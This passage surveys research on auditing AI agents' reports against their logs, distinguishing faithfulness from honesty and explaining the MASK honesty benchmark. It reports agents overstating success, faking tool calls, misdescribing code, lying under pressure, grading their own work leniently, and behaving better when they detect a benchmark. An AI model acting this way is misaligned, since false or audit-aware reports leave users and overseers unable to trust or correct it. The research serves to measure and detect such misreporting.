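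The card for the previous version, Claude Fable 5, includes a test closer to data-to-text generation. A model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. According to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Fable 5's 4.6% looks inconsistent with OverclaimBench, the review tasks of Smyth and colleagues, where it misled in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The gap may arise because a failed test leaves a log entry that the model can report, while an unread file leaves none, so the model has to notice the omission itself.

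OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover more than false reports, so false reports may not have fallen by half. Outside researchers using OverclaimBench found 34 misleading reports in 40 runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These numbers can't be used to rank the three companies because the tasks, judges and definitions all differ.

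In a small test of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, a false description at first misled a person reading the log. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which its author calls very tentative, reports that an automatic grader marked some of the model's runs as cheating. After skimming them, peralice suspected that the grader had bugs, because the model's account of its solutions seemed honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had described numbers slightly different from those in its code, and that the difference changed what the code did. The log contained both, but only the code was evidence of what the model had built.

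### Agents that answer questions from databases

An agent that answers a question from a database translates the question into a query, runs the query, and puts the result into a sentence. Comparing the sentence with the result checks only the last step.

Suppose a shop's database records the stock of each product once a day, and the shop had 40 kettles on every day of a 30-day month. A manager asks how many were in stock at the end of the month. The agent runs a query that adds up the daily figures, then answers, "There were 1,200 kettles in stock." The answer matches the query result, but the correct number is 40.

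Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, call a wrong answer a "silent hallucination" when the query runs without an error and the user sees nothing wrong. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions about a retail database. Given only the structure of the database, the models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly. Accuracy rose to about 68% for all three models when the researchers added a short document that defined the company's terms and gave rules such as which table to use for online sales.

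Both researchers work for Cube, which makes software for supplying such definitions, so they have an interest in the result. But even with the document, almost a third of the answers were wrong, and checking each sentence against its query result might not have caught any of them.

Checking the query itself is harder. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite NL2SQL-Bugs, a benchmark of 2,018 expert-annotated examples, on which the best language models recognised faulty queries with only 75% accuracy. A checker can't determine from the database structure alone whether "sales" includes cancelled orders. It needs the same definitions as the agent, and the user needs to see which definition the agent applied.

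### What the log cannot settle

The record may lack the entries needed to check an agent's report. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of their initial 395 disputed claims because the records did not establish the state of the work. Some agents also delegate parts of a task to other agents, whose actions may be in separate logs. Smyth and colleagues had to merge these logs before they could tell which files an agent had left unread.

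A log can also contain false entries. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A log is reliable evidence only if the agent cannot write to it or alter it.

**Events outside the log.** The maintainer in the worked example may have approved the change by phone, so the claim of approval may be true even though the log doesn't support it. A log can also record an action that did not have the expected effect. *AgentSWE* warns that a "completed" entry does not prove that the files ended up in the right state.

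Some effects of an agent's actions are safe to infer without checking. In one session, an agent installed a software package and reported that the installation had created a file, as it normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file, but the researchers accepted it. Evaluators of match reports must also decide whether to accept inferences, such as a program's statement that a Suns home game took place in Phoenix.

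If an agent reports "I reviewed every file carefully," the log can show whether it opened every file, but it doesn't directly measure care. The number of lines read is a rough substitute. In 18% of the OverclaimBench runs in which the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. A log also cannot establish why an agent chose one solution over another, or whether a false report was a lie.

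A single log entry can confirm that the agent ran 48 tests, but a checker must search the whole log to confirm that no test failed at any point. Entries also go out of date, because if the agent edits a file after the tests pass, the result no longer applies to the finished work. In one *AgentSWE* run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version it had run. A checker therefore has to find the last relevant entry and confirm that it applies to the final version.

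A test can pass without showing that the work is right. In one session from Yang and colleagues' data, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, the program hung. Reporting that the test passed would have been faithful to the log, but the agent's assurance about the real program went beyond it.

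### Which checks need a judge?

A program can check some claims with a lookup or a simple calculation. Others require a person or a language model to interpret the claim or the evidence.

| Claim | What to compare it with | Method |
|---|---|---|
| "I edited two files." | The list of changed files | Lookup |
| "All 48 tests passed." | The last test run after the final edit | Lookup |
| "I read every file." | The file contents that the tools returned | Calculation |
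| "The change is live." | The version that is running and the version with the change | Lookup, if the log records both |
| "The maintainer approved it." | The project's approvals or messages | Lookup in another record |
| "The task is complete." | The user's request and the finished work | Judge |
| "This fixes the crash." | A test that reproduces the crash | Judge, to decide whether the test is relevant |
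| "I checked it carefully." | Files opened and lines read | Neither, except as a rough guide |

Even when a report can be checked by looking up an entry in the record, the checker has to know what the entry means. In another session, an agent ran a tool that checks code for style errors and kept only the line of output showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean." But the tool prints that line of output even when it finds errors, and a later run found one.

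OverclaimBench uses a program to determine which files the agent read and a language model judge to decide only what the report claims about them. The judge never sees the full log, so it cannot overlook an entry, although it can still misread the report.

Designers can also make reports easier to check. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state which version the agent tested, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. Sethi and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. False reports fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, and the status was accurate in more than 99% of the answers that included one. A program can find this line with a simple text search and warn the user about a failed retrieval without interpreting the rest of the answer.

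## Does faithfulness to a source show that a model is honest?

If an agent reports that all 48 tests passed when the log shows 45 passes, the report is unfaithful to the log. The agent may have lied or misread a line. Unlike faithfulness and factual accuracy, honesty depends on what the speaker believes.

### Source, world and belief

Suppose a model writes one sentence about how many points Marc Gasol scored against the Suns, using a table that lists either the correct 18 or a clerk's mistaken 19.

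| Table | What the model believes | What it writes | Faithful | True | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 19 | 19, since it knows no better | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 19 | 18, remembered from training | 19 | Yes | No | No |
| 19 | 18, remembered from training | 18 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | 24, after misreading Mike Conley's row | 24 | No | No | Yes |
| 18 | 18 | 24, to please a fan of Gasol | No | No | No |

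An audit against the table cannot separate the last two rows, because the table and the sentence are the same in both.

Tests with counterfactual inputs require the behaviour in the third row. That behaviour is dishonest only if readers take the model's sentence as its own assertion. "The box score gives Gasol 19 points" is faithful, true and honest, and a model that doubts the figure can add that 18 is probably right. A true statement can also be dishonest. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* mentions a speaker who asserts something it does not believe and happens to be right.

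In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods and honest if it avoids stating what it does not believe. An honest system with many false beliefs will therefore mislead people sincerely. They propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. This standard covers lies but doesn't require anyone to prove what the system believed. A wrong number is likely to count as a negligent falsehood if the right one was in the prompt.

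### How MASK measures honesty

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that many tests presented as measures of honesty give higher scores to models that know more. Their benchmark, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), compares a model's statements with its answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

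1. **Pressure.** The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. **Belief.** In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. **Comparison.** Another language model extracts the answer that each response gives to the proposition. "Some people say" doesn't count as an answer. A program then compares the statement made under pressure, S, with the belief, B.

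The response is a lie if S ≠ B. The program calculates accuracy separately, by comparing B with the correct answer.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they list, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), in that they contradicted their own knowledge more often.

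The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. After removing the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time, which suggests that most of the recorded lies were not the result of the judge misreading an answer.

Some newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top honesty score is 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.3%, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores 53.0%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model, a model specialised in programming. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found that honesty differs greatly between model families and that bigger models are not necessarily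 more honest. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, two of seven recent models were much more honest than the original trend predicted, while most of the others followed it.

Scores can also fall from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the company's other models since Claude Mythos Preview, because it more often followed system prompts to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning described the claims as false but the request as "low-harm".

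xAI had set itself a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK. The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the company then released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this raised no serious concern because people would use the model mainly for coding. That is a weak defence, since users of coding agents often rely on the agents' own reports of what they did.

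### What a MASK score leaves out

The published honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so it counts evasive answers and missing beliefs in the model's favour. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. Suppose a model answers honestly in 45% of examples, evades in 25% and lies in 30%. Its score is 70%. If it evaded instead of lying, its score would rise to 100% without any more honest answers. The forum post *smarter models lie less* objects to the measure for this reason. In the original study, no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples.

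MASK also checks only one proposition per response. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often lied about something else in the same answer. A judge that read whole transcripts agreed poorly with MASK's labels and frequently found lies in responses that MASK classified as honest. According to the paper, this is less of a problem when comparing models, since large differences between them should still be visible.

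A faithfulness audit checks every claim that the source covers, so it would catch some of those other lies. It also closely resembles one part of MASK, the 27% of examples on Scale Labs' leaderboard in which the system prompt supplies the facts and encourages the model to tell the user something different. These examples include no questions about the model's beliefs, on the assumption that the model believes the facts it was given. That assumption is reasonable for one sentence in a short prompt but not for one of the 628 records of a basketball game, because models sometimes attach a value to the wrong row.

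An audit can show that a statement is unfaithful to a source the model had. Missing information then can't explain the error, but the model may still have misread the source.

### Errors that lean one way

A large number of errors can provide evidence about whether a model is honest that a single error cannot. Careless errors should not depend on who benefits from them, but a model that slants its reports in its own favour will make more of the errors that make it look good.

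Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, each from the log of a different test run. A random half of the prompts describe the work as the agent's own, and the rest describe it as another agent's. An auditor who doesn't know which prompt the agent received finds that 80 reports give the wrong number of passed tests.

| Whose work the prompt describes | Errors that flatter the work (too many passes) | Errors that do not (too few passes) |
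|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 32 | 8 |
| Another agent's | 21 | 19 |

If flattering and unflattering errors were equally likely, 32 or more of the 40 errors about the agent's own work would be flattering in only about one in 11,000 such audits. But if most test runs succeed, an uncertain model may default to the usual result and report too many passes, even without a bias toward making its work look good. The earlier network that described Frederick Parker-Rhodes as a footballer made this kind of mistake.

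The reports on another agent's work control for that habit, which should affect both groups alike. An auditor who notices false successes more easily than false failures would also distort both groups. So the important comparison is between the groups, where 80% of the errors about the agent's own work were flattering, compared with 53% of those about another's. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, and it suggests that the errors depend on whose work the agent thinks it is describing.

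Anthropic used a similar design to test how Claude Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts of unacceptable behaviour. Anthropic told the model either that Claude had produced the transcripts or that another company's model had. It scored the same transcripts more leniently when told they were Claude's, though by only 0.1 points out of ten.

Overstated success was also the most common mistake that agents admitted in Yang and colleagues' coding sessions. But that evidence has no such control, and users may be quicker to challenge a false claim of success than a false claim of failure.

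Even a controlled result doesn't prove that the agent had counted the failed tests correctly. Training that rewarded reports of success could produce the same bias in a model that never counted them. To check, an evaluator can borrow MASK's method by giving the model the same log in a new conversation and asking neutrally, several times, how many tests failed. If the model consistently answers "three" but its report claimed that none had failed, the report contradicts an answer the model can readily give. If it gives the wrong number here too, a misreading is the better explanation.

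### True statements that mislead

Suppose an agent rewrites a program, measures its speed on ten tasks, and finds that it is faster on two and slower on eight. The agent reports, "Image loading is 15% faster and search is 9% faster." Both claims match the log, so content precision is 100%, yet most readers would conclude that the program had improved.

Content recall is only 20%, but it would be the same for a report that mentioned one improvement and one slowdown, so an evaluator also needs to look at which results the agent left out. An agent that picked two of the ten results at random would pick both improvements only once in 45 reports, on average. A single report like this may reflect a harmless habit of starting with good news, so an evaluator should check whether the pattern appears across many reports and whether it changes when the slower version is the agent's own.

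Another test is to show people only the report, ask whether the program became faster overall, and compare their answers with the log. This would also catch the context errors that every program missed in the basketball shared task.

Ren and colleagues deliberately limited MASK to explicit falsehoods, so it does not measure omissions, but other evaluations do. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes Liar's Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive responses that includes strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 scores the omission of facts that a user would clearly find important and, separately, the model's failure to disclose its own bad or lazy work. Anthropic's definition of honesty also includes avoiding "technically-true-but-misleading statements", according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude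 Mythos Preview. All of these require a judge to decide what a reader needed to know, which is harder than comparing a number with a log.

### Does dishonesty require intention?

Many philosophers define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to accept. Ren and colleagues adopt this definition but don't test for intention. They wrote scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone, and they treat the intention as part of the scenario. This is less convincing for the disinformation prompts, about half of which openly ask for a falsehood, because the person asking isn't deceived, though later readers may be.

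People also disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Ren and colleagues use "belief" for an answer that stays consistent when nothing pushes the model to change it. Their larger models gave consistent answers more often, which makes the term more useful but doesn't settle whether models really have beliefs.

One reply is that intention matters little to the people affected. A developer who releases broken code because of a false report suffers the same loss whether the agent lied or misread the log. Anthropic researchers who used MASK scenarios to study lie detection take a similar position. They consider it a failure if a model asserts one thing when asked neutrally, asserts the opposite under pressure, and then repeats that second claim when challenged, whether one calls this lying or inconsistency.

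This reply seems right for deciding whether to trust a particular report, but the cause of an error also helps predict the next one. If a model misreads long logs, it will do so whether or not it is being audited, so an audited sample should represent its other work fairly well. But a model that misreports when it expects to benefit may behave better during an audit. In peralice's small test, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. Auditors should therefore sample reports from ordinary work where they can, and vary what the model has to gain.

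Willingness to lie is also different from skill at lying. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK honesty scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception and found no significant relation. GPT-5 scored high and still won about as often as the average model. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate link.

### Another meaning of "faithfulness"

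Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. That is a separate property from faithfulness to a source.

Suppose a user supplies the table for the Phoenix game, asks who led the Grizzlies in scoring, and adds, "I think it was Conley." The model's reasoning describes comparing every player's points, and its answer, "Conley", is faithful to the table. But if the model answers "Gasol" whenever the user suggests Gasol, the suggestion probably determined the answer, and the reasoning left that out. An evaluator can discover this only by changing the prompt, because the table doesn't show how the model chose its answer.

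Anthropic's "unfaithful thinking" score measures whether the reasoning contains behaviour that would surprise someone who had seen only the final output. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on it than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5.

Written reasoning can still provide evidence about honesty, as it did when Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the moon-landing claim was false. The lack of such an acknowledgment is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic found the same model unusually good at controlling what its reasoning contains. A model could therefore knowingly misreport a table without revealing this in its reasoning.
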